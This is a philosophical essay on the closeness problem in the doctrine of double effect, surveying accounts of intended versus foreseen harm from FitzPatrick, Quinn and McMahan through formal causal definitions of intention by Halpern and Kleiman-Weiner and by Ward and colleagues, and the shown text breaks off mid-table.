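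The criterion applies to states of affairs, not acts. Someone who turns a trolley may perform a single act that is both a turning and a killing, but the trolley's being turned and the man's being killed are two states of affairs, and the first causes the second. The factory's destruction likewise causes the civilians' deaths. A crushed skull, by contrast, constitutes serious injury or death without logically entailing it.

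The terror bomber might say that he intends only an impact that will leave people looking dead. FitzPatrick replies that being hit by lethal bombs in that way constitutes being killed.

The hysterectomy is harder, because the fetus dies at about the same time the surgeon removes the womb. FitzPatrick says that the death and the removal are still distinct events because they happen to different objects. If you pull away a plank that you need while someone is standing on it, he falls and is injured, but removing the plank doesn't constitute his injury. Time can also separate events. Someone who cuts an attacker on Monday, to distract him long enough to escape, need not intend the attacker's death from the wound on Tuesday.

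Unlike most of its rivals, this criterion gives an answer in cases like Johnston's, where the attackers need an explosion but not the deaths. FitzPatrick imagines an attacker who plans to bomb an evacuated city so that the enemy government, watching from far away, will believe that thousands have died. He learns that the residents have returned and bombs the city anyway, though his plan doesn't depend on their being there. FitzPatrick holds that obliterating an area constitutes destroying whoever lives in it, much as erasing a computer file constitutes erasing the text inside, so on his view the attacker intends the deaths.

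FitzPatrick's argument about areas threatens his other verdicts, though. He says that the tactical bomber aims only at the munitions factory, while an area bomber uses a weapon too blunt to single it out. But suppose the smallest bomb that will destroy the factory also flattens the streets around it. The size of a blast is a matter of degree, so the verdict depends on whether we describe the means as destroying a factory or a district. The surgical cases raise the same difficulty. A surgeon who destroyed a cancerous womb in place, instead of removing it, would destroy a region with the fetus inside. By the argument about areas, she would intend the death, although neither she nor the surgeon who removes the womb has any use for the fetus.

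Chyrowicz makes a related objection. Removing a womb does not generally constitute a death, but perhaps it does when the womb contains a fetus too young to survive outside it. FitzPatrick can insist that the womb and the fetus are different objects, but the returned residents and their city are different objects too.

FitzPatrick also makes an exception for constitution by convention. At some universities, a failing grade may constitute ineligibility for financial aid. A teacher who knows this can still give a deserved failing grade without intending the student to lose the aid, because other people made the rule. This case is close to Khaitovich and Özgün's taxpayer example, and it shows that FitzPatrick does not think constitution alone makes a harm intended.

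FitzPatrick doesn't try to define constitution by necessary and sufficient conditions, and he thinks any such definition would impose false precision. This is a reasonable defence of grey areas, but it helps less when critics and defenders disagree about whether a central case, such as the hysterectomy, falls in one.

### The package deal and felt closeness

Another way to count the deaths as intended is to say that people choose whole outcomes. This view, which Michael Bratman called the package deal, comes from Wilfrid Sellars. It holds that an agent who seriously considers a plan's foreseen effects and then adopts the plan intends all of those effects. According to Delaney, it combines the ideas that we choose entire scenarios and that choosing a scenario means intending everything significant in it.

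Bratman's reason for rejecting the package deal comes from what intentions do. Chyrowicz lists three roles, which Bratman illustrates with a terror bomber who plans to kill the children in a school:

1. An intention sets further problems to solve. The bomber has to work out which bombs and what time of day will kill the children.
2. An intention rules out conflicting plans. If another useful operation would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, he will block it.
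3. An intention guides what the agent does. If he learns in the air that the children have moved to another school, he will change course.

The tactical bomber knows there is a school beside the factory. He thinks hard about the children and decides the military gain outweighs their deaths. But he doesn't work out how to kill them, has no reason to block an evacuation, and will not follow them if they move. Choosing is therefore not the same as intending, since he has chosen a scenario that includes their deaths but has none of the dispositions that go with intending them.

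This explains the difference between Bratman's two pilots, but it does not solve the closeness problem. As critics have noted, the cavers also lack the three dispositions towards the man's death. They pick the place and strength of the charge to clear the exit, they would gladly use another way out, and they would call for help if he survived.

In 2006, Delaney proposed "intention consolidation" to count more effects as intended than Bratman's roles allow, without counting the whole package of effects. It applies when two effects have what he called felt closeness, and he offered two versions. In Johnston's case, the attackers might have a single complex intention, to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians, or two intentions that a rational agent cannot separate. Delaney admitted that both versions strain ordinary language. On the first, the deaths are part of the means although they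 are useless. On the second, which he preferred, the attackers intend the deaths as an end although they find them repugnant.

Delaney didn't expect felt closeness to settle every dispute. Some fishermen find tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them, and cast their nets over both. He was inclined to say that the fishermen intend to catch and kill the dolphins, but he thought reasonable theorists could disagree.

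Delaney gave up the proposal after criticism from Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, and conceded that his method for identifying the complex intention had amounted to the package deal. He came to think the closeness problem "technically intractable" and compared its defenders to Justice Potter Stewart, who said that he could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. He also recommended that philosophers stop producing ever more precise versions of double effect, though he predicted that they would ignore him.

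### Does double effect need a criterion?

Nelkin and Rickless argue in *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015) that no existing solution to the closeness problem works. Chyrowicz reports several of their objections, including one to the philosopher Alison Hills. Hills accepts that the cavers could in principle intend only to blow the man up, but thinks it likely that they also intend his death, because most people would rather make sure he died than leave him to suffer in a terrible state. Nelkin and Rickless apply this reasoning to the craniotomy. A more compassionate surgeon has more reason to want the child dead, so a kind surgeon intends to kill the child while a callous one may not.

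They also object to Ralph Wedgwood, who tries to avoid the question of whether an agent intends death by asking instead whether the agent intends a bad state of affairs. He counts a state of affairs as bad if a person of good character would regard news of it as bad news, and events bear this out. News that a trolley has hit a man is bad, while news that someone has diverted a trolley is not. But it is also bad news that someone has diverted a trolley onto a track where a workman is stuck, or has removed the womb of a pregnant woman. The verdict therefore depends on how much detail the news includes, and Wedgwood needs some reason for leaving the workman out.

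T. A. Cavanaugh offers a simpler defence, that a craniotomy surgeon who plans to crush a child's skull already plans to do grave physical harm to an innocent person. Cavanaugh deliberately avoids calling this a plan to kill. Nelkin and Rickless object that this doesn't explain why the surgeon cannot intend the crushing without intending the death. But if double effect also forbids intending grave injury, it may not need that explanation. Joshua Stuchlik sides with Cavanaugh in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017), a reply to Nelkin and Rickless. In his 2021 chapter, Stuchlik goes further and argues that critics have exaggerated the problem and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness.

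Bennett himself noted that a defender of double effect could redescribe what the terror bomber intends as a lengthy disintegration of civilians' bodies. That is surely bad enough to forbid, even if the bomber does not intend it to be permanent. Lawrence Masek, whom Chyrowicz also discusses, accepts that neither the cavers nor the surgeon need intend a death. He points out that people often pursue one effect while resisting another that comes with it. For example, someone may switch on a reading lamp and turn up the air conditioning to remove the bulb's heat.

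But forbidding intended injury does not cover every case. Johnston's attackers need only an explosion and a signal, not an injury to anybody. The defender would have to excuse them as far as intention goes, or find another ground for condemning them.

### Circularity and Knobe's experiments

Any criterion can be adjusted to match the four standard verdicts, a practice Delaney calls backsolving. To rule it out, he quotes McIntyre's condition that the line between intended and foreseen effects must not "directly or indirectly reflect judgments of permissibility". McIntyre adds that the standard for what counts as intended must not be so narrow that every regrettable aspect of a means becomes a side effect, since double effect would then restrain only sadists and psychopaths.

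Delaney believed that consolidation met both conditions, with at most a "benign" circularity. But felt closeness has no content apart from people's reactions to cases. FitzPatrick is in a better position, because whether a crushed skull constitutes an injury is not a moral question. But he too relies on which claims about a person's intentions sound natural or sophistical. If moral disapproval influences those reactions, a philosopher can adjust a criterion to fit moral verdicts without noticing.

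Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that whether people call a side effect intentional depends partly on whether they think it is bad. In a study published in 2003, he gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

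Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who orders his squad to take a hill and doesn't care how this affects his soldiers. When the move put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% of participants said he did this intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. Many Labs 2, a replication project, repeated the chairman experiment with several thousand people and reported in 2018 that the difference was again large.

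In each pair of stories, only the value of the side effect changes. Its place in the agent's plan and the agent's indifference to it stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gilbert Harman with first noticing the pattern in 1976 and asks whether a distinction people draw this way can be a neutral basis for moral judgments.

The experiments leave open whether a neutral distinction exists. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, whereas double effect depends on whether an agent intends a harm as an end or a means. People may use "intentionally" for harm that someone knowingly causes without caring, and Masek warns that the contrast between intentional and accidental effects is not the one that double effect needs. On Bennett's explanatory account, neither chairman intended the effect on the environment, since it does not explain why he acted.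 The same account implies that the terror bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths, the unwelcome result that led philosophers to look for a criterion of closeness.

How close a harm feels to what the agent intends can depend on one's prior moral views. Someone who already thinks craniotomy is wrong may for that reason find the crushing of the fetus's skull inseparable from its death, while someone who thinks it permissible may find the two easy to separate. Warren Quinn tried to avoid such disputes by asking whether the agent's plan involves the victims, instead of whether the agent intends to harm them.

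## Prohibiting the use of people instead of the intention to harm

In a blog post, Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows, with a target made up of the things it is wrong to intend. A criterion of closeness broadens the arrows, so that an agent who intends something close enough to a death counts as intending the death. One can instead leave the arrows thin and enlarge the target. The terror bomber may then be right that he doesn't intend anyone's death, but the doctrine forbids something else that he does intend.

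### Direct and indirect agency

Warren Quinn extended double effect to cover more than intended harm. *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (Quinn 1989) distinguishes two ways of harming people. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve his purpose, and this contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, either he plans no such involvement, or the involvement he plans does not contribute to their harm. Quinn's version of double effect demands a stronger justification for direct agency than for equally harmful indirect agency, though a large enough good can justify either.

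Under this definition, the harm need not be intended or useful. The craniotomy surgeon may intend only to make the fetus's skull smaller, but his agency is direct because he intends that effect on the fetus, the operation works by means of it, and the fetus dies of it. The surgeon who removes a cancerous womb intends no effect on the fetus inside, so her agency is indirect. The terror bomber who needs the civilians only to seem dead still intends his bombs to strike them, so his agency is direct. The tactical bomber has no use for the people near the factory, so his agency is indirect.

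Quinn also compared two groups of doctors facing a deadly disease with too few resources. One group treats the patients who are easiest to cure, while the other leaves the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. Both groups leave some patients untreated, but only the second makes use of those patients' going untreated.

Quinn's rationale was loosely Kantian. He held that an agent who harms people directly treats them as if they were there for his purposes, and that people should serve a goal only voluntarily if their involvement will deprive them of life or freedom. This fits the case of the soldier who throws himself on a grenade, since he volunteers. But his agency is still direct, because he involves himself in a plan that kills him, and so is the agency of someone who uses lethal force in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if Quinn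 is right, these acts need some justification other than the traditional one, which is that the deaths are side effects.

### Jack and Sam

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition of direct agency covers people it shouldn't. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is sitting there. Too embarrassed to explain, Jack invents a story about music at the coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack deliberately got Sam to leave, Sam's leaving served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result. Jack also violated one of Sam's rights by deceiving him, so the case meets Quinn's requirement that the act violate a right. Jack therefore fits the definition, though he hardly belongs in the same category as the terror bomber.

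An obvious repair is to require that the harm come from the specific aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library. The drive to the coffeehouse, which led to Sam's death, was only one way to achieve that, so Jack's agency counts as indirect under this requirement.

But the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead, which Hollywood special effects might have achieved as well as killing them. The repair therefore makes his agency indirect too. It doesn't help to say that the deaths result from a step in his plan, dropping bombs on the civilians, because sending Sam to the coffeehouse is equally a step in Jack's plan. To separate the two cases, Quinn would have to say how tight the connection between the useful aspect and the harm must be, which is the closeness problem again.

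Quinn could instead apply his distinction only to harms that the agent foresees. Fischer and colleagues respond with a second version of the case, in which Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects Sam to die. They think Jack still resembles the tactical bomber, because Sam's death is of no use to him. This version is a weaker objection to Quinn, because Jack now resembles the craniotomy surgeon at least as much. Each needs somebody out of the way and knows that his method will be fatal. A defender of Quinn who counts the surgeon's agency as direct can therefore count Jack's as direct too.

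Another of their cases is harder to answer. A terror bomber aims at a school but misses and hits a hospital. What he intended for the schoolchildren never happened, so it did not contribute to anybody's harm, and his agency is indirect. Missing the target therefore makes the terror raid easier to justify, which is strange.

### McMahan's revision

McMahan avoids this result by classifying acts by what the agent intends and believes, whether or not the plan succeeds. He also objects to Quinn's restriction to acts that violate a right. Quinn needed the restriction because summoning someone for jury duty also involves her in a plan at some burden to her, and nobody thinks this requires a special excuse. But the restriction exempts too many acts. Suppose you ask your rich uncle to go out in a storm to close your car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him and you will inherit. Asking him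 to go does not violate his rights, since it would not if you wished him well. Or suppose a passer-by is about to give an accident victim first aid, at some risk to herself, when she notices his organ donor card and lets him die so that two of her friends can have his organs. If he had no right to such risky help, her conduct is not especially objectionable under Quinn's principle.

McMahan drops the restriction. On his definition, an agent engages in potentially harmful direct agency if he strictly intends an effect on a person that meets one of these conditions:

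1. The effect is itself bad for the person.
2. The agent believes that the same effect is bad for the person under another description.
3. The agent believes that the effect is causally sufficient, in the circumstances, for significant harm to the person or a high probability of it.

The third condition covers the terror bomber, who believes that bombs landing on civilians will kill or injure them. It also covers Jack if he knows about the race, but not if he doesn't. To deal with jury duty, McMahan adds "nullifiers", facts that cancel the usual objection to direct agency. They include the victim's consent, her guilt, and her having a duty to do what the agent intends for her. If you turn a flame-thrower on a murderous attacker, your agency is direct even if you intend only to stop him, but his guilt makes the act permissible. McMahan thus keeps Aquinas's verdict on self-defence but gives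 up his explanation. He admits that this leaves it puzzling why one may kill a morally innocent attacker.

Johnston's case is difficult because all three conditions require an intended effect *on a person*. McMahan's definition applies to the attackers only if an explosion overhead already counts as an effect on the people below.

### A right not to be used

Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, keep Quinn's distinction but apply it only when the good cannot be achieved without harm to someone, the harm is the smallest that will achieve the good, and the agent foresees it. Jack's case falls outside these limits, since he could have asked Sam to move. Quinn holds that the objection to being used depends on some other right that the act violates. Nelkin and Rickless instead defend an independent right, which would explain what is wrong with the plans of the nephew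 and the passer-by.

Fischer and colleagues had already raised doubts about any such Kantian rationale. They point out that the people near the munitions factory did not consent to die either, so if lack of consent makes terror bombing wrong, it should also count against tactical bombing. They also compare two ways of saving valuable books from a bomb in a library. You can send Mary to fetch the bomb without telling her what it is, or you can carry it to the table where she is working and run. She dies in both cases. You use her only in the first, but the second seems no easier to justify. This example is weaker than it looks, because saving books does not come close to justifying either death. A principle that requires a somewhat stronger justification for direct agency makes a difference only when the good at stake is nearly large enough to justify the death. The objection about consent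 still stands, and Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, argues that no rationale yet offered for double effect succeeds, including Quinn's.

None of this settles what it takes for a plan to involve a person. In another post, Pruss (2020) raises what he calls the molecule problem. An agent can intend one thing without intending what it constitutes, so a bomber might say that he intends to rearrange certain molecules and that the person they make up is not part of his plan. This sounds as sophistical as the cavers' plea, and it relies on the same feature of narrow intentions. Pruss concludes that Quinn's account needs some further solution to closeness.

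### Plans, tools and byproducts

Victor Tadros emphasizes the victim's role in the agent's plan rather than what happens to the victim. According to Walen, in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Tadros holds that using another person as a means is forming plans or intentions in which that person serves as a tool for one's ends. A plan can give someone this role without including any harm to them. Tadros published *Wrongful Intentions without Closeness* in 2015.

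Walen objects to making wrongdoing depend on the agent's motivation in this way. Delaney discusses a pair of cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson that shows why someone might object. Two doctors give terminally ill patients the same dose of morphine, foreseeing that it will kill them. One wants to relieve pain, while the other enjoys watching people die. Thomson agrees that the second doctor is a worse person but denies that this makes giving the morphine impermissible. If she is right, a victim's role in an agent's plan is evidence about the agent but does not decide whether the act is permissible.

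S. Matthew Liao draws the opposite lesson from malicious agents. He argues that Quinn's version is as vulnerable to the closeness problem as the traditional one, but that a theory based only on victims' claims would leave out something essential, because intentions matter. Defenders of victim-based theories deny that the malicious cases show that intentions matter. Even if Liao is right about these cases, they show only that some intentions matter, and nobody finds a sadist's intention to kill hard to identify.

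Jacob Bronsther, discussing the difference between terror bombing and strategic bombing in the law of war, suggests that agents often intend a whole causal process as their means. He holds that a byproduct the agent expects to result directly from this process is morally equivalent to an intended outcome. The terror bomber intends the process of blowing up civilians, so their deaths are morally equivalent to intended deaths even if he needs them only to seem dead. The strategic bomber intends the process of blowing up a factory that happens to have civilians nearby.

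The difficulty is separating the process from its surroundings. As with FitzPatrick's criterion, the verdict depends on how broadly one describes the means. The attackers in Johnston's example could reply that their process is setting off a bomb and that the residents are part of the surroundings.

### The strict view

Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle keep both the narrow account of intention and the traditional ban on intentional killing, and accept what follows from them. Catholic moralists use "direct" for harm that a person intends as an end or a means, which is not Quinn's sense. In *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001) would rather drop the word and speak of what a person intends and what he accepts as a side effect.

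Finnis, Grisez and Boyle hold that what a person intends depends on the proposal he adopts. The child's death is not part of the craniotomy surgeon's proposal, so they accept Hart's point that it is a side effect. This conclusion was inconvenient for Grisez, who firmly opposed abortion.

Critics answered that a craniotomy is direct killing. Finnis and colleagues replied that in the kind of self-defence Aquinas permitted, the defender also does something lethal to another person's body without intending the death. Steven Long objects to this use of self-defence. He argues in *A Brief Disquisition Regarding the Nature of the Object of the Moral Act* that the essential physical character of an act always belongs to what the agent chooses and cannot be a mere side effect. The theologian Jean Porter thinks that Grisez uses traditional language here to express non-traditional views.

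On the narrow account of intention, though, Finnis and colleagues have the stronger argument. Someone who says that neither the soldier on the grenade nor the defender with the flame-thrower intends a death has no neutral reason to say that the surgeon does. Long can reject this conclusion only by counting what one does to a body as part of what one intends, and then has to explain why this doesn't make the defender a murderer.

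The drawback is that the same reasoning applies to the cavers and to a terror bomber who really does need people only to appear dead. A defender of the strict view can still condemn them, since it may be unjust to impose a death on someone even as a side effect, but can no longer do so by appealing to the ban on intentional killing.

### Removing people from the model

Computer scientists have had to define "means" precisely enough for a program to apply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describe a situation as a set of logical statements about people, objects, events and times. To test whether a harm is a means to a later goal, their program takes these steps:

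1. Check that the statements entail both the harm and the goal.
2. List every entity that the description of the harm names.
3. Delete every statement that mentions any of these entities.
4. Count the harm as a means if the remaining statements entail that the goal fails.

(The formula they print subtracts the wrong set of statements, keeping those that mention the entities, but their explanation makes the intended test clear.)

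They tried it on two trolley cases, in which a trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills a third person. If the third person were deleted, the diversion would still save the two, so the death is a side effect. In the other, the agent pushes the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. If this person were deleted, nothing would stop the trolley, so the death is a means. The program approved the diversion and rejected the push, which failed only this condition.

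The table shows the test's results for the cases that cause trouble for double effect, assuming the most natural model of each, alongside the results of Quinn's distinction. For Johnston's case, the entry under Quinn is Quinn's verdict on a similar example from David Lewis.

| Who dies | Quinn's distinction | Entity-removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians who need only seem dead | Direct | Means |
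| Civilians near the factory | Indirect | Side effect |
| Residents in Johnston's case | Direct | Side effect |
| Fetus in a craniotomy | Direct | Side effect |
| Fetus in a hysterectomy | Indirect | Side effect |
| Fat man in the cave | Direct | Side effect |

The test easily handles the seeming deaths, because without the civilians there are no bodies to look dead and the enemy does not surrender. Bennett divides the harm into a useful part and a useless part, but this does not affect the test, because the people are the same whether the harm is modelled as death, as death until the war ends or as a lengthy disintegration.

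The same feature explains the results for the craniotomy and the cave. In both cases the victim is an obstacle; if the fat man were absent, for example, the exit would be clear. The test identifies people whose presence helps the agent, but not people the agent needs out of the way. Tests that fix the outcome and leave the person in place can give different answers in these cases.

The test can also count too many harms as means. Suppose a painkiller makes a patient sick before it relieves her pain. Deleting the patient removes the relief along with the sickness, so the sickness counts as a means to the relief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object, and they call the definition a first cut.

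The result also depends on which entities are in the model. If the civilians' bodies are listed separately from the civilians, deleting the civilians may leave bodies that still look dead, and the deaths become a side effect. This is a formal version of the molecule problem. Whoever writes the model has to decide whether a person and their body are one entity or two.

In Johnston's case, the bomb, the signal and the surrender would all remain if the residents were removed, so their deaths count the same under the test as those near the factory. In Lewis's version, enemy leaders see the explosion from far away an instant before it kills anyone. Quinn classified this as direct agency because the bomber aims to explode bombs over the civilians, which involves them in something even if it does not yet affect them physically.

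But the tactical bomber also explodes bombs near civilians. Quinn can excuse him because the civilians' presence does not further his purpose, yet the residents' presence doesn't further the purpose of Johnston's attackers either. Fischer and colleagues give the harder case of a bomber whose final approach creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy the city is gone. The approach also releases the bombs automatically, and he cannot stop them. Even the explosion is useless to this bomber. Quinn must either call this indirect agency or say that the illusion involves the civilians, which would leave "involve" with hardly any meaning.

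The entity-removal test gives a different answer for Johnston's case if the model changes slightly. The commander's screens register explosions over civilian targets. If "civilian target" is a label on a place, the label still applies after the residents are deleted. But if the model defines a civilian target as a place where those residents live, the place stops being a civilian target once they are deleted. The screens then have nothing to register, the commander does not surrender, and the deaths count as a means.

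Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, come closer to Quinn by asking how an action affects people instead of deleting them. On the first of their two readings, an action treats a person as a means if it brings about something that affects the person and without which one of the agent's goals would fail. The crushed skull in a craniotomy meets this definition. For Johnston's attackers, the answer depends on the modeller's list of which events affect which people. If the modeller lists the explosion as affecting the residents, the attackers treat them as a means. But if the modeller also lists the explosion at the factory as affecting the people nearby, the tactical bomber treats them as a means too, since the factory would not burn without that explosion. In Lindner and Bentzen's own trolley model, the person on the side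 track is not treated as a means, because they list his survival as affecting him but not the pulling of the lever.

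## Counterfactual tests of what an agent intends

Deleting the victims from a model removes more than the harm to them. In the cave case, it also removes the body blocking the exit, which is why Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test classes the fat man's death as a side effect. In his third Tanner lecture, Bennett instead left everybody in place and changed only whether they die. On his explanatory account of intention, we can find out what a person intends by working out how they would have acted with different beliefs. He asked both pilots whether they would have been less likely to fly if they had believed that no civilians would die.

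The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no, but whether they do depends on which other beliefs each must give up along with the belief about the deaths.

### What the pilots have to imagine

Suppose a pilot changes only this belief and whatever logically follows from it. The terror bomber still believes his raid will break the enemy's morale, and the tactical bomber still believes his raid will destroy the factory, so both would fly.

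Suppose instead that a pilot also changes every belief he takes to be causally connected with the deaths. The terror bomber now expects no deaths, and therefore no collapse of morale, so he stays at home. But the tactical bomber stays at home too, because he is sure that nobody can destroy the factory without killing the people beside it. If he expects no deaths, he also expects the factory to survive.

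Bennett's solution was to let each pilot revise his beliefs about what the deaths would cause, but not about what would have caused the deaths. The terror bomber still concludes that morale will hold, but the tactical bomber no longer concludes that the factory will survive, because its destruction does not depend on the deaths.

| What the pilot revises besides the belief about deaths | Terror bomber less likely to fly? | Tactical bomber less likely to fly? |
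|---|---|---|
| Only what follows by logic | No | No |
| Everything causally connected with the deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Only what the deaths would cause | Yes | No |

The revision that separates the pilots is an intervention on the variable "deaths". Setting deaths to 0 removes the arrow from bombing to deaths but keeps the arrow from deaths to morale. When both pilots stay at home, they are treating the absence of deaths as evidence that the raid failed. When both fly, the terror bomber has set deaths to 0 but kept morale at the low level he was counting on, which blocks the effect of deaths on morale that gave him his reason to bomb.

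Bennett was satisfied that this gave a clear sense in which one pilot intends the deaths and the other does not, but he denied that the difference had any moral weight. Both pilots give the same answer if they revise nothing further, and they also agree if they revise everything. Their answers differ only if they may reason forwards from the deaths but not backwards, and Bennett could not see why anyone should care about that. It matters whether a wound comes before or after what a surgeon does, since one surgeon may be stitching it and another inflicting it, but the civilians' deaths come after what either pilot does.

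Bennett also considered an objection about how the pilots would react if you, the only civilian, survived the raid. The terror bomber would have a reason to drop another bomb on you, while the tactical bomber might be delighted. Bennett replied that this matters only if you have some chance of surviving, whereas the doctrine of double effect is supposed to distinguish the pilots even when your death is certain. But Bennett's own test depends on what a pilot would do if he believed something that he is in fact certain is false, so Bennett can hardly dismiss another such question because its situation will never arise. He could still say that the terror bomber's readiness to try again makes him no worse than a tactical bomber who would go to any lengths to fly over your house.

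### Intending to affect a variable

The computer scientists and psychologists who formalized Bennett's kind of question mostly set aside its moral significance. They wanted a definition that a program could apply, or that an observer could apply to a program. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) starts from the idea that you intend to affect something if you would not have acted had your action made no difference to it.

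This simple version fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If only Rufus's death is worth anything to Louis, the simple version works, because he would not plant a bomb that made no difference to Rufus but would plant one that made no difference to Sibella. But suppose each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were about to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple version then implies that he intends to kill neither.

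Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set that meets two conditions:

1. If every variable in the set took the value it would have under *a*, whatever the agent did, some alternative to *a* would be at least as good for the agent in expectation.
2. No smaller set contained in this one has that property.

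If both deaths were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 to Louis, as much as planting the bomb. If only one death were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both deaths, so Louis intends to affect both. In the original story, the set containing only Rufus's death is sufficient, so the second condition excludes Sibella's death.

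The result also depends on which alternatives the agent's choice is compared with. Daniel, a philanthropist, can pay for five schools and four clinics, pay for two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run, so he picks the first, which is worth 8. If he were going to get the five schools regardless, he would switch to the second programme, which would then be worth 9, but he would not switch if he were going to get the four clinics regardless. When both alternatives are considered, the test therefore implies that he intends to affect only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is wrong and avoid it by comparing his choice only with doing nothing, which makes both the schools and the clinics intended. They let the modeller choose the comparison and admit that people may disagree about the right one.

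A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends a particular value of a variable only if the agent thinks that value is possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

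Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's use of the best value. In their example, a content recommender gains utility when a user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender the most utility, but the recommender cannot make anybody fall asleep. They argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule implies that the recommender intends a sleeping user to "watch" but does not intend an awake user to watch, which is the wrong way round.

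Their own definition concerns particular outcomes. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she would not water them.

The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with some alternative policy π̂, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. An agent following π intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y for which

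```
E_π[ΣU]  ≤  E_π̂[ΣU_(Y_π|W)]
```

and Y is minimal. The left side is the total utility that the agent expects from π. The right side is what the agent would expect from π̂ if the variables in Y kept the values they have under π. W lists the random circumstances, or settings, in which each variable keeps its value. Minimality means that the inequality fails if one drops anything from Y or from the settings in W.

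Distinguishing between settings resolves the case of the sleeping user. He would "watch" whatever the recommender did, so fixing the outcome in the setting where he is asleep changes nothing, and a minimal W excludes that setting.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout adds 10 to Bob's utility and starting the fire subtracts 1, so the left side is 9. His alternative is to leave the garage alone.

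- With the payout guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is worth 10. Since 9 ≤ 10, Bob intends to get the payout.
- With the destruction of the car guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is worth 0. Since 9 is greater than 0, the inequality fails.
- With both guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is again worth 10, but this set is not minimal, because the payout is enough without the car.

So Bob does not intend to destroy the car. He does intend the garage to burn, because if it were going to burn anyway, he would get the money without starting the fire. Ward and colleagues wanted this result because they think anyone who intends an end also intends the intermediate steps that lead to it.

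### The path theorem

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to cause an outcome, the causal diagram must contain a directed path from the agent's decision, through the variable for that outcome, to the agent's utility. This follows because Y must be minimal. If the decision does not influence a variable, that variable would have the same value under the alternative policy, so guaranteeing it adds nothing. If the variable does not influence utility, guaranteeing it does not change what the agent gains. In either case, one can drop the variable from Y.

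The converse is weaker. For any diagram with such a path, one can choose the rules that connect the variables so that the agent intends the outcome, but the path alone doesn't establish that the agent intends it. If Bob likes Alice and would be sorry about the loss of her car, an arrow runs from the car to his utility, and a path runs through the car. But if burning the garage is worth 6 to him and losing the car lowers his utility by 3, then guaranteeing only the loss of the car makes the alternative worth −3. He would still prefer to burn the garage, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

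The theorem undermines the hope that a formal test would solve the closeness problem. In Johnston's case, no causal path runs from the deaths to the attackers' utility, so under Ward and colleagues' definition the attackers cannot intend the deaths, whatever numbers one puts in. The same is true of the craniotomy if the diagram has separate variables for the crushed skull and the death. The formal test therefore matches the narrow conception of an intended means and Bennett's view.

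Ward and colleagues also show that the path condition is the same as the condition for an instrumental control incentive, a concept researchers use to predict what an artificial agent would benefit from controlling.

### Removing an outcome and guaranteeing it

Bennett asks what the agent would do if the harm did not occur, whereas Ward and colleagues ask what the agent would do if the harm were guaranteed whatever it did. Like Bennett, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues remove outcomes, deleting them from the diagram to see whether the agent's best policy changes. Do removing an outcome and guaranteeing it ever give different verdicts about what the agent intends?

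In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice has three reasons to give to charity. She wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the gift costs 7. Giving is then worth 5, and keeping the money is worth 0.

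| Outcomes changed | Value of giving if they are removed | Value of keeping the money if they are guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 5, so she gives | 0, so she gives |
| Tax deduction | 1, so she gives | 4, so she gives |
| Tax deduction and friends' good opinion | −3, so she keeps the money | 8, so she keeps the money |

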